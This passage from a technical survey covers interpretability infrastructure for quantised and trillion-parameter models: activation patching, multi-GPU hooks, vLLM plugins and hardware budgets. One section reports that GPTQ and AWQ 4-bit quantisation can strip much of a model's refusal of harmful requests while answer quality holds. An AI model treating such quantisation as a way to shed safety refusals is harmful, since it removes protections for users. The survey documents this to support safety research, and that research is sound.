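Activation patching gives more direct evidence about how a quantised model works. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied it to factual prompts such as "The capital of X is" in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They quantised the models with GPTQ and selected the facts that each model knew at 16 bits. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B got 2,116 of its 7,777 facts (27%) wrong, while the other three got about 12% wrong.

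To study the lost facts, Zhou and colleagues took activations from the 16-bit model and inserted them into the quantised one. In the 4-bit copy of Llama, inserting them in the early layers at the last token of the subject (the country, say) did much to restore the right answer. They also set activations to zero, one place at a time, to see which ones the answer depended on. The 4-bit model depended on the same token and layers as the original, but less strongly. Its circuit for recalling a fact was still in place, but it carried a weaker signal.

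At 2 bits the circuit disappeared. Inserting correct activations at the subject hardly helped, because the later layers could not process them. More than 30% of the signals that switch MLP neurons on or off had flipped, and the attention heads no longer concentrated on particular tokens. Quantising only the first two layers of Llama to 2 bits and leaving the other 30 at 16 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 42%, even on facts that the 4-bit model had kept.

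Zhou and colleagues partly repaired the 4-bit damage in Llama by keeping its first two layers at 8 bits, which recovered 68% of the lost facts and raised the average to only 4.25 bits per weight. Some of this gain may be luck, because they had chosen facts that one particular rounding lost. Many of these were probably borderline, and any other rounding might have recovered some. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the damage built up evenly over the layers, and protecting the most vulnerable weights recovered 40% and 34% of the lost facts.

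Rounding activations as well as weights does similar damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the inputs of every layer to 4 bits in four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Even with settings tuned for perplexity, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on trivia questions without reference text fell by 10 to 23%. The models lost rare facts most often. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three knew as one that they all knew.

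In 33 of 34 pairs of settings, the one with the higher perplexity also lost more trivia answers. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two quantised copies, though it understates how much each has lost.

Much of the damage from quantisation can occur in a small part of the network. In tests on three models, Sathyanarayanan and Xu traced the loss of one ability, looking up information given earlier in the prompt, to a few dozen attention heads. Keeping those heads at 8 bits did not restore the ability.

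### Refusals that disappear while quality holds

The largest changes in these studies are in behaviour. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. It measured how often each copy refused harmful requests and how good its ordinary answers were, using metrics such as BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer. In seven of the eleven copies that used GPTQ or AWQ at 4 bits, answer quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 12 percentage points.

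| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A language model judged which answers were refusals. When Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 of the answers, every one of these copies stayed in the same category. GGUF copies did better, and at about 4 bits or more their refusal rates changed by less than 3 points according to the judge. GPTQ and AWQ fit their rounding to sample text, and they may have done worse because ordinary sample text contains few refusals.

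Kadadekar computed the refusal direction in the 16-bit, GPTQ and AWQ copies. Its cosine with the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantised copy, including those that had nearly stopped refusing, so it gave almost no warning of the change in behaviour. By Varshney's argument, that figure should be compared with a noise floor. Even an unchanged direction would not show that the model still acts on it.

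This fits with the stability of Duan's probes. A probe at the end of a prompt detects whether the request is harmful, and the model can encode this and still answer. This distinction matters a lot to a researcher studying why a model refuses, because the 4-bit copy on their GPU may hardly refuse at all.

### How large the tested models were

The largest model in these systematic tests is Qwen2.5-32B, which Sathyanarayanan and Xu used in one additional check. All the others have 12 billion parameters or fewer. None of the studies includes a model above 70 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model, so they omit most of the models that researchers can run only after quantising them.

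The results do not show clearly whether findings survive quantisation better in larger models. In Kadadekar's table, the loss of refusals shrinks from over 60 points in Llama 3.2 1B to about 22 in the 3B version and 12 to 16 in Mistral 7B, but Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, does not fit the pattern. In Duan's SAE study, Gemma kept slightly fewer features than Pythia at 4 bits, despite having about 30 times as many parameters. A larger hidden size gives a probe more numbers over which errors can cancel, but more layers give errors more chances to build up.

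In mixture-of-experts models, unlike dense ones, quantisation can change which weights process a token, because a small error in the router's input can change its choice when experts' scores are close. Developers often keep the router at higher precision, but its input still contains rounding errors from all earlier layers.

### What is safe at 8 bits and what to check at 4

At 8 bits, most findings about a model's internals should hold for the 16-bit original. Nearly all SAE features survived even crude rounding, the refusal direction moved by less than a degree, and refusal rates in 8-bit GGUF copies changed by less than 3 points. However, Phi-2 lost 17 points on film reviews, so researchers have reason to check that the copy can still do the task under study. Resetting a probe's threshold is also worthwhile. Llama 3.1 70B takes about 72 GB at 8 bits and just fits on one 80 GB H100, so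 a researcher with that GPU has little reason to go down to 4 bits for probing or steering on short prompts.

It makes sense for a researcher using a 4-bit copy of a model to first compare its behaviour with the original's. To study why the model refuses, recalls a fact or makes a certain mistake, the researcher needs to know that the copy does so about as often as the original. This requires only output text, which a hosting company that runs the model at its original precision can supply for a few dollars. A prompt that the copy answers differently is a poor basis for a claim about the original.

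Conclusions about where a model handles something seem fairly safe at 4 bits, since Zhou and colleagues found the same layers and tokens at work. Directions need a noise floor, which researchers can get from the quantised copy by splitting the existing prompts in half and computing the direction on each half. Individual SAE features and rare facts need the closest check, a direct comparison with the 16-bit model on the same prompts. A few hundred prompts are enough to compare probe scores or a handful of strong features, and a machine that keeps most of the 16-bit weights in main memory can process them overnight.

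Researchers who report a finding from a 4-bit model should also name the exact file and quantisation method. Kadadekar's results for GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ differ by tens of points on the same models, so "Llama 3.2 1B at 4 bits" doesn't adequately describe what someone studied.

Evidence from Zhou and colleagues suggests that a model quantised to 2 bits with GPTQ can't be used to infer the original's circuits. Newer formats that mix 2-bit weights with more precise ones may preserve the circuits better, but each would need its own test.

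### Models that exist only in 4 bits

Kimi K3 is a different case because Moonshot seems to have published no 16-bit version. Probes and SAEs trained on the activations of the official 4-bit model describe the model that Moonshot released, so their findings do not have to transfer to an original. The studies above mostly rounded models that had finished training, whereas K3's weights went through quantisation-aware training, so there is no reason to expect the same loss of refusals or facts.

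The K3 a researcher studies can still differ from the one in deployment, for instance if the researcher leaves the activations unrounded or uses weights converted to NVFP4. These differences are probably small, but a probe's threshold is sensitive to small shifts, so a probe meant for a deployed K3 should have its threshold set on activations produced as they are in deployment.

The same problem arises with community versions that compress K3 below 4 bits. A copy that averages 2.5 bits is a stand-in for the official 4-bit weights, just as a 4-bit Llama is for the 16-bit one, and it needs the same checks against the official release.

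Without a 16-bit version of K3, nobody outside Moonshot can measure how 4-bit weights changed the model. Repeating Duan's or Varshney's experiments on a large model published in several precisions, such as Ergo, would test a mixture-of-experts design and more than 70 billion parameters, two conditions not covered so far.

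## Inspecting a model that does not fit on one GPU

Llama 3.1 70B can fit on a single 80 GB GPU when quantised, but Ergo takes 626 GB even in its 4-bit version. To inspect a model of that size, a researcher can split the weights over several GPUs, or keep most of them in main memory or on disk and load them as needed. Splitting the weights over GPUs keeps the model fast but spreads its activations across them. Using main memory or disk requires at most one GPU, but the model may take seconds to generate each token.

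### Splitting a model by layer

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. Llama 3.1 70B takes 140 GB at 16 bits, so two 80 GB GPUs can each hold 40 of its 80 layers. The first GPU runs the prompt through layers 1 to 40 and sends the residual stream, 16 KB per token, to the second, which runs layers 41 to 80.

Placing whole layers on different GPUs is the easiest way to split a model for interpretability, because each layer's activations stay complete. A hook on layer 60 works as it would on one GPU, provided the software attaches it on the GPU that holds that layer. Hugging Face's Transformers, the Python library that most researchers use to load open-weight models, can spread the layers over the available GPUs with one setting and run them all from one program, so the researcher doesn't have to know which GPU holds layer 60.

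The drawback is speed, because only one GPU works at a time on a single prompt. Inference servers avoid leaving GPUs idle by sending the next batch into the early layers while the later layers are still processing the previous one.

### Splitting each layer

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across the GPUs, so that they all work on the same token at once. With four GPUs, each one computes 7,168 of the 28,672 hidden activations in a Llama 3.1 70B MLP, so a hook on one GPU captures a quarter of them.

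To turn that list into the MLP's output, each GPU multiplies its own numbers by the matching weights and adds up the results. In the quantisation example, the weights 0.50, −0.31, 0.08 and 0.02 multiplied the activations 1, 1, 1 and 10 to give 0.47. If one GPU has the first two weights and another has the rest, they get 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19 and 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28. Neither subtotal is meaningful by itself, so the GPUs exchange and add them in an operation called all-reduce, after which both have 0.47.

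A hook therefore records different values depending on where it is placed. On the MLP's internal list, it records only a slice. Just before the all-reduce, it records a list of subtotals, which has the expected 8,192 entries but the wrong values. This mistake is harder to notice because the shape is correct. After the all-reduce, it records the complete residual stream, so placing a hook on every GPU saves four identical copies.

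The 2026 post *vLLM-Lens* describes a plugin for the vLLM inference server that reads the residual stream on only one GPU in each tensor-parallel group but steers on all of them. If a researcher added a steering vector on one GPU alone, that GPU's copy of the residual stream would differ from the other three, and the next layer would combine results from two different residual streams. By contrast, a researcher patching a single attention head can overwrite its output only on the GPU that has it, because the 64 heads in a layer are divided among the GPUs.

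*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for researchers who do need the scattered pieces, and it avoids communication between GPUs. Each GPU saves its part and labels it with its position in the layout, and the researcher joins the parts afterwards. The same labels work when a server spreads a mixture-of-experts model's experts over the GPUs. The activations inside an expert then exist on only one GPU, and only for the tokens that the router sent there.

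### Why inference servers get in the way

The vLLM-Lens post reports that Transformers runs at roughly a tenth of vLLM's speed. The difference hardly matters for a few hundred prompts, but for a trillion-parameter model and millions of tokens a researcher will want an inference server such as vLLM or SGLang. These servers are fast because they rearrange the work, which breaks several assumptions that a simple hook depends on.

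Servers merge the tokens of whatever requests have arrived into one long list instead of keeping each prompt separate. If the eight-token Birmingham prompt follows a five-token prompt from someone else, its tokens occupy rows 6 to 13, and the activation for its last token, "is", is in row 13. A hook receives only the merged list, so the researcher also has to save the server's record of where each request begins.

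Servers also split long prompts into chunks to limit the memory one request uses. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token document passes through the model in three pieces, and the activation for token 9,000 is in row 808 of the third. Someone unaware of the chunking would save three sets of activations that look unrelated but come from the same document.

Normally the CPU launches each GPU operation separately. *CoRun* (2026) explains that Nvidia's CUDA software can instead record a sequence of operations as an execution graph and replay it with a single launch, which saves a lot of time when the model generates one token at a time and each operation is short. A Python hook is not part of the recording, so it doesn't run during a replay. Each recording also has a fixed batch size, so servers record several sizes and pad the batch up to the nearest, for example from 31 tokens to 32.

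Prompts vary too much in length for recording to be worthwhile, so servers commonly launch operations one by one while reading a prompt and replay recordings only while generating. A researcher who collects activations from existing text may therefore never have the problem, but one who steers a model while it writes will. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which builds safety checks into a running server, solves it by making the copying step part of the compiled model, so that the recording includes it. The step also writes a counter, and the system refuses a request if the counter shows that the copy did not happen. A researcher could use the same kind of counter to detect a hook that has silently stopped working.

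Some activations never exist in a fast server, because optimised attention routines combine several steps and don't produce the table of which token attends to which. Yu and colleagues could not read this table, called the attention pattern, from vLLM without changing those routines. They also found that hooks on the queries and keys, two other parts of the attention calculation, slightly changed the model's output at 16-bit precision, because saving an intermediate result forces the GPU to round it. Hooks on the residual stream left the output identical to the last bit.

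### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives the most detailed account of inspecting a trillion-parameter model. The company wanted to train an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking and estimated that it needed activations for 3 billion tokens. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken nearly a year.

Its engineers modified a copy of SGLang, changing only what they needed. An SAE can train on existing text, including answers the model wrote earlier, so the pipeline only had to read text, not generate it. Reading uses the GPUs much better because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel. It also let the engineers ignore recorded graphs. The model ran on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, and the engineers captured activations at the end of a layer, after the GPUs had combined their results,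 so there were no slices to put back together.

The remaining difficulty was moving the activations to main memory without pausing the model for each transfer. Goodfire's pipeline first copies the activations to a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is very quick, and adds a record of the copy's location and its tokens to a queue. The model then continues running while a separate CPU thread reads these records and moves the copies to main memory. Another thread splits the merged batches back into documents, works out each token's position from the chunk it arrived in, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

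The pipeline processed 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU node. From that, the cost of the whole job follows:

3,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 14,000 tokens per second ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 hours

Ten nodes, each with its own copy of the model, finish the job in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours in total. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware. Goodfire does not name the GPUs, but Hyperstack's K3 deployment implies a price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,000, which is modest for a company and almost certainly less than the cost of the engineers' time.

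The activations took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token. Each node had to move only about 200 MB per second off its GPUs, which a single disk can handle. Saving activations from all 61 layers would have required 12 GB per second, more than most disks can write. Goodfire could run a fast pipeline partly because it had already decided which layer to study. A researcher who hasn't chosen a layer would do better to compare layers on a small sample first.

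Goodfire trained an SAE on the result and used its features to steer the model, including while the model was writing its reasoning. The steering code builds on the same modified server. The post gives examples but doesn't measure how reliably the steering worked.

### Plugins for vLLM

Few academic groups can maintain their own version of an inference server, and during 2026 several teams released plugins that add hooks to an unmodified vLLM. With IBM's vLLM Hook, released in March, a user lists layers or attention heads in a configuration file, and the plugin either saves their activations or changes them, for instance by adding a steering vector. According to the *vLLM Hook* paper, vLLM's built-in method for exporting activations requires loading a second, smaller model meant to speed up generation, which leaves less memory for the key-value cache.

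The early version of the plugin was slow. In May, Yu and colleagues tested it on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, saving the residual stream at every layer. The first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds to appear, compared with 12 to 34 without the plugin, because the model waited for every copy to reach main memory and the server could no longer replay its recorded graphs. In November, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) released a rewritten version, described in *vLLM Hook v1*, that by default does the copying inside those graphs. They describe the remaining slowdown as small but give no figure.

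Yu and colleagues' own tool, DMI-Lib, resembles Goodfire's design, with a reserved buffer on the GPU and separate threads that empty it. In tests on batches of text, it slowed models by 0.4 to 6.8%, compared with 34 to 60% for ordinary PyTorch hooks at the same places. The connection between GPU and main memory still limits speed. When the model only processed prompts, a small set of hooks made the test 13 to 32% slower. With 325 hooks, which included attention patterns, the test took seven to eight times as long. Buffering cannot prevent this if the GPU produces data faster than the connection can carry it. The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for a trillion-parameter model on several nodes.

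vLLM-Lens has a record on larger models. It supports tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and the post reports how long it took to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play conversations, using nodes with four H100s each.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | H100s used | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
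| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Testing a probe on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, took 16 GPUs for less than five minutes, or about 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with the 480 GPU-hours Goodfire used. The hard part for researchers is getting access to 16 GPUs at once, because the test itself takes very little time.

The plugin handles only the residual stream. According to its package page, *vLLM-lens*, users who want other hooks need to edit the source code. In the post's tests on a smaller model, OPT-30B, the plugin was 8 times faster than Transformers with ordinary hooks, 45 times faster than TransformerLens (a popular interpretability library), and about 20% slower than vLLM without capture. The developers acknowledge that they ran these tests on the cluster for which they had tuned the plugin.

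Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, released its own vLLM-based software in August. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) lists 34 standard places to read or change activations and reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek V4-Flash. The team compared the output of more than 50 models with that of other tools and found errors in several of them, so anyone using a new tool has good reason to run the same comparison on a small model first.

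### A workstation with four GPUs

Researchers can split a model across GPUs without a data centre. For *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) used one machine with four 48 GB GPUs. Together, these GPUs have 192 GB of memory, which can hold Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits when tensor parallelism splits the model across them.

Desai and colleagues studied the logit lens, a method that applies the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. For the Birmingham prompt, it might show "Alabama" as the top prediction in the middle layers and "Montgomery" at the end. The older program they compared against ran the model again for every layer it examined. They instead save the activations while the model generates its answer and convert them all into predictions at the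 end.

| Tokens written by Llama 3.1 8B | Running the model again for each layer | Saving activations in one run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 166 s | 4 s |
| 300 | 498 s | 15 s |
| 500 | 833 s | 20 s |

The speed rose from 0.6 to between 20 and 25 tokens per second. Both programs ran on the same four GPUs, so the gain comes from the method, not from splitting the model. An 8-billion-parameter model would have fitted on one of these GPUs. The paper's other figures are less dependable. The caption of its summary of speeds across models still contains a reminder to replace dummy values, and its steering results refer to layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

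Enthusiasts have gone further and split models across several small computers. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) explains how to run Kimi K2.5 on four desktop machines with llama.cpp. On Nvidia's developer forum, *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster* describes the full model running in someone's home on sixteen of the company's small GB10 computers, at about 15 tokens per second and using a little over 2,000 watts.

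### How slow is slower memory?

A computer has to read every weight it uses for a token, which sets an upper limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, has 32 billion active parameters, so at 4.25 bits per parameter its bytes per token are 32 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8, or 17 GB. The limits in the table use round figures for typical hardware.

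| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Upper limit for a 32-billion-active model |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU memory | 3,000 GB/s | 176 tokens per second |
| Main memory of a server | 300 GB/s | 18 |
| Main memory of a desktop computer | 90 GB/s | 5 |
| Fast disk | 7 GB/s | 0.4 |

A dense trillion-parameter model would read 531 GB per token and be about 31 times slower in every row. Slower memory is practical for the largest open-weight models only because nearly all of them are mixture-of-experts models.

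The software also has to decide where to do the arithmetic. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which keeps the attention parts and a few experts on the GPU and all the experts in main memory. When a token needs an expert that isn't on the GPU, the software can copy the expert over or let the CPU do the calculation from main memory. Over a connection of 32 GB per second, copying 17 GB for every token would limit the model to about two tokens per second. A CPU with fast main memory can beat that, even though it does arithmetic much more slowly than a GPU. Copying becomes worthwhile when a large batch sends many tokens to the same expert, because the GPU then does a lot of work per copy.

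### Trillion-parameter models on hobbyist hardware

Several published runs come close to the formula. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* reported that a Reddit user had run Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens per second on an older Xeon workstation. The machine had a consumer GPU with 12 GB of memory (an RTX 3060) and 768 GB of Optane, a discontinued type of Intel memory that is two to three times slower than ordinary main memory but was cheap second-hand. It used 192 GB of ordinary memory as a cache for the Optane, and llama.cpp divided the calculation between CPU and GPU. If the model was stored at about 4 bits per weight, 4 tokens per second requires reading 68 GB per second, a little over half the theoretical maximum of the machine's six memory channels.

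Storing the weights in fewer bits makes the model faster because there is less data to read. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5* lists a 240 GB version at 1.8 bits and estimates a speed of around 10 tokens per second with 256 GB of main memory and one 24 GB GPU. Given the 2-bit results described earlier, a researcher would need to be cautious about treating that copy as a stand-in for the original.

The slowest runs read the experts from disk. Tom's Hardware's *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* describes an engineer's software that runs GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, in 25 GB of main memory. On his machine, with a 1 GB/s disk, it generates 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second. If GLM-5.2 has the same 40 billion active parameters as GLM-5, each token requires about 20 GB of parameters at 4 bits. Reading them from disk would take about 20 seconds, or 0.05 tokens per second,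 which matches the lower end of the reported range.

Kimi K3 has run from disk on a laptop. In a discussion on K3's Hugging Face page, the WASTE engine's developers reported 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. The engine keeps the parts that every token uses in memory and reads about 17 GB of experts per token from a disk that delivers 12.8 GB per second. At that speed, the reading should take 1.3 seconds. Each token takes about 3 seconds in total, and the developers attribute slightly more than half of that to reading. To reduce the data read, they re-encoded K3's experts from 4 bits to about 3, so the laptop runs a more compressed copy of the model.

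At a third of a token per second, a 500-token answer takes 25 minutes. That is too slow for steering experiments, which may need thousands of answers.

### Why fixed text suffers less

Much interpretability work doesn't require the model to generate text. A researcher training a probe already has the prompts, so all the tokens can go through the model together. The limit of one read per token then no longer applies, because each expert the software reads from disk can process every token routed to it.

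Suppose a researcher has Ergo's 626 GB of 4-bit weights on a disk that delivers 7 GB per second, and a dataset of 100,000 tokens, say 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. The software reads the first layer, runs all 1,000 prompts through it, keeps the resulting residual streams, discards the layer's weights and reads the next one. Reading the whole model takes

626 GB ÷ 7 GB per second ≈ 90 seconds

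whether one token or 100,000 tokens share the pass. Between layers the software has to keep only the residual stream, which for 100,000 tokens would be about 1.4 GB at Kimi K2's hidden size. If Ergo has roughly 60 layers, each takes about 10 GB, which fits on a consumer GPU.

The arithmetic takes longer with more tokens. Goodfire's speed works out to about 56 trillion multiplications per second per GPU. At that rate, one GPU would need about 100 seconds to process 100,000 tokens with Ergo's 55 billion active parameters, so the GPU and the disk would be busy for about the same time. An ordinary gaming GPU would take several times longer, but still only minutes.

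Writing new text needs a separate pass for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Ergo reads about 29 GB per token at 4.25 bits, which takes 4.2 seconds from the same disk, so writing 100,000 tokens as a single text would take almost five days. Writing 100 texts of 1,000 tokens each at the same time lets them share passes, but this still takes 1,000 passes of up to 90 seconds each, or up to about 25 hours in total.

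The sharing works because a large batch uses most of the experts. If Ergo routed tokens to experts at random, 100 tokens would use 96% of the 256 experts in a layer. Real tokens overlap more, so they use fewer, but *Dynamic Expert Quantization for Scalable Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2025) reports that larger batches use over 60% of a layer's experts in some cases. This hinders software that tries to keep only the popular experts on the GPU, but it lets a researcher with fixed text use nearly everything read from disk many times.

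Measurements show the same gap on a smaller scale. In WASTE, processing 16 prompt tokens together cuts the data read from disk by a factor of 2.35. In *Benchmarks :)* (2025), the Hugging Face user sousekd ran a DeepSeek model with its experts in a server's main memory and the rest on an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer GPU. The machine read an 8,192-token prompt at 447 tokens per second and wrote new text at 17, a ratio of 26. A commenter in another discussion on the K3 page ran a 2-bit copy of DeepSeek V4-Flash on CPUs alone, which read at 50 tokens per second and wrote at 15. The ratio was only about 3, probably because there was no GPU to do the extra arithmetic that a large batch allows.

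At 447 tokens per second, the 100,000-token dataset takes under four minutes, a million tokens take 37 minutes, and Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would take 78 days. A single server with enough main memory is therefore fast enough for probing a very large model or running the prompts to make a steering vector, but too slow for training a large SAE.

Activation patching runs can also share passes, because they don't depend on each other. A full sweep of a 200-token prompt on Kimi K2 takes 12,200 runs, and thousands of them can go through the layers together. Attribution patching requires reading the weights at least twice, because the backward pass uses the layers again in reverse order.

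When an experiment does need text that the model wrote, a researcher can generate the text and record the activations in separate steps, on different machines if necessary. Goodfire worked from answers prepared in advance. To record which experts a model uses, *SeqMoE* (2026) generates the texts first, then packs several of them into a single pass that generates no new text. A researcher could buy the answers from a hosting company and run them through their own slow copy of the model overnight. The activations would be nearly the same as those in the host's copy when it wrote the text, if both copies use the same weights and precision. This does not work for steering, where the altered model has to write the text.

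### Apple computers

Apple's own chips have one pool of memory that the GPU and CPU can both use directly. A Mac with 128 GB can use most of it for a model, and a researcher's analysis code can read activations without copying them.

PyTorch's interpretability libraries are mostly designed for Nvidia hardware. *Democratizing Mechanistic Interpretability* (Schacht, 2026) therefore presents mlxterp, a library built on Apple's MLX software. It wraps each part of a model in code that saves the part's output and can replace it, which lets researchers read about 196 places in a typical model. It supports activation patching, the logit lens and steering, and can zero activations, scale them or add noise to them. As of January 2026, support for SAEs was still in development. Schacht modelled the commands on those of NNsight, which can also run experiments on remote servers, so a researcher could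 develop an experiment on a Mac and repeat it on a larger model elsewhere.

Schacht is unclear about how large a model this allows, writing that a 70-billion-parameter model exceeds current consumer hardware even with aggressive quantisation, but also that Apple's machines offer up to 512 GB of memory. Llama 3.1 70B takes 37 GB at 4.25 bits, so it fits on many Macs. Speed is the tighter limit. Generating each token requires reading all the weights, so a laptop chip that reads about 300 GB per second can generate at most about eight tokens per second. The article's examples all use a 1-billion-parameter model. Schacht also warns that models converted to Apple's format may behave differently from the originals, so they need the same checks as any other converted copy.

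### The skills each route demands

Researchers need only ordinary Python skills to have Transformers spread a model's layers over GPUs, main memory and disk. The library copies each layer to the GPU when it is needed, and normal hooks still work. A graduate student who can write a probe for a small model can therefore write one for Llama 3.1 70B, and the main difficulty will be the slow speed. mlxterp requires about the same skill, plus some willingness to fix things when MLX lacks a model or a feature.

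The vLLM plugins need a little more Python and considerably more system administration. Someone has to get the server running across several GPUs or nodes, with matching versions of the drivers, vLLM and the plugin. This may take days the first time on a university cluster, and it is often where a research group without technical staff gives up. Once the server is running, reading or steering the residual stream takes a few extra settings per request. Adding a new kind of hook requires knowing whether each GPU holds a slice, a subtotal or a complete copy of the data at that point in the model. According to the vLLM-Lens post, AI coding agents add hooks to the plugin fairly easily, though they struggled to reason about vLLM itself.

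Running a model from main memory or disk with llama.cpp is easy if the researcher only wants text, and hobbyists do it by following published instructions. Getting activations out is harder, because llama.cpp is written in C++ and Python hooks don't work in it. The layer-by-layer method for fixed text takes perhaps a few hundred lines of PyTorch, but the researcher writing it has to understand the model's file layout and number formats, since a mistake in either can produce plausible but wrong activations. The researcher can easily test the code on a small model of the same family, where the result should match an ordinary run almost exactly.

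Goodfire's approach requires people who know how an inference server schedules requests, how GPUs and CPUs transfer data without waiting for each other, and how to write tens of terabytes to disk while keeping track of which token each row belongs to. These are systems engineering skills, and few interpretability groups outside companies employ a systems engineer.

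## What hardware researchers have and what it can run

The memory formula can also be solved for the largest model that a machine can hold. The table below reserves 20% of GPU memory for the key-value cache, saved activations and working space. A GPU therefore needs 1.25 times as much memory as the weights take up, which is near the low end of the range in the AWS guide. An 80 GB GPU has 64 GB for weights, enough for 32 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter or 120 billion at 4.25 bits.

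| Hardware | Total GPU memory | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 4.25 bits | Examples that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 24 GB GPU (RTX 3090) | 24 GB | 10 billion | 36 billion | Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, Qwen3.5 27B at 4 |
| One 48 GB GPU (A6000) | 48 GB | 19 billion | 72 billion | Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits |
| One 80 GB GPU (A100 or H100) | 80 GB | 32 billion | 120 billion | Qwen3.5 27B at 16 bits, gpt-oss-120b at 4 |
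| Four 80 GB GPUs | 320 GB | 128 billion | 480 billion | Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits, Llama 3.1 405B at 4 |
| Eight 80 GB GPUs | 640 GB | 256 billion | 960 billion | GLM-5 at 4 bits |
| Eight 192 GB GPUs (B200) | 1,536 GB | 610 billion | 2.3 trillion | Nemotron 3 Ultra at 16 bits, Ergo at 4 |
| Eight 288 GB GPUs (B300 or MI355X) | 2,304 GB | 920 billion | 3.5 trillion | Nemotron 3 Ultra at 16 bits, Kimi K3 at 4 |

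The limits apply to total parameters, not active ones. The fifth of GPU memory left free is enough for probing, steering and most patching, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large model would need another GPU.

### Four GPUs for a few days

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a single project. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. The most popular cards were the RTX 3090, the A6000 and the A100, and only 10% of respondents had access to H100s. Among other things, 57% used their GPUs for model analysis.

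The team recruited a small, self-selected group through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth. The group included a professor at an American liberal arts college who had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. Its 96 GB of GPU memory can hold Llama 3.1 70B at 8 bits but not at 16.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They questioned 229 first authors about 312 papers and extracted hardware details from several thousand conference papers published between 2022 and 2024. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and the median for accepted papers was four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

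Hao and colleagues also compared the published GPU counts for 140 papers with the authors' own answers. In 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15% they had used fewer. Some respondents said the extra GPUs went to experiments they left out of the paper.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 5,360 named both a GPU model and a number of GPUs. Among the 2025 papers that gave a number, 36% used one or two GPUs, about 52% used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. Researchers mostly got more computing power by moving to newer cards. The median paper's largest setup could do 91 trillion 16-bit calculations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, the combined rating of four A100s.

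A typical group therefore falls in the fourth row of the table, if its A100s are the 80 GB version. Nvidia also sold a 40 GB version, which halves the limits. With the 80 GB version, the group can study a model of up to 128 billion parameters at full precision, or up to 480 billion at 4 bits. About 88% of the 2025 papers that gave a number used eight GPUs or fewer, and eight 80 GB GPUs can't comfortably hold a trillion parameters even at 4 bits. These counts cover only the GPUs used for each paper, however, and some groups may have had access to more.

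### Industry and universities

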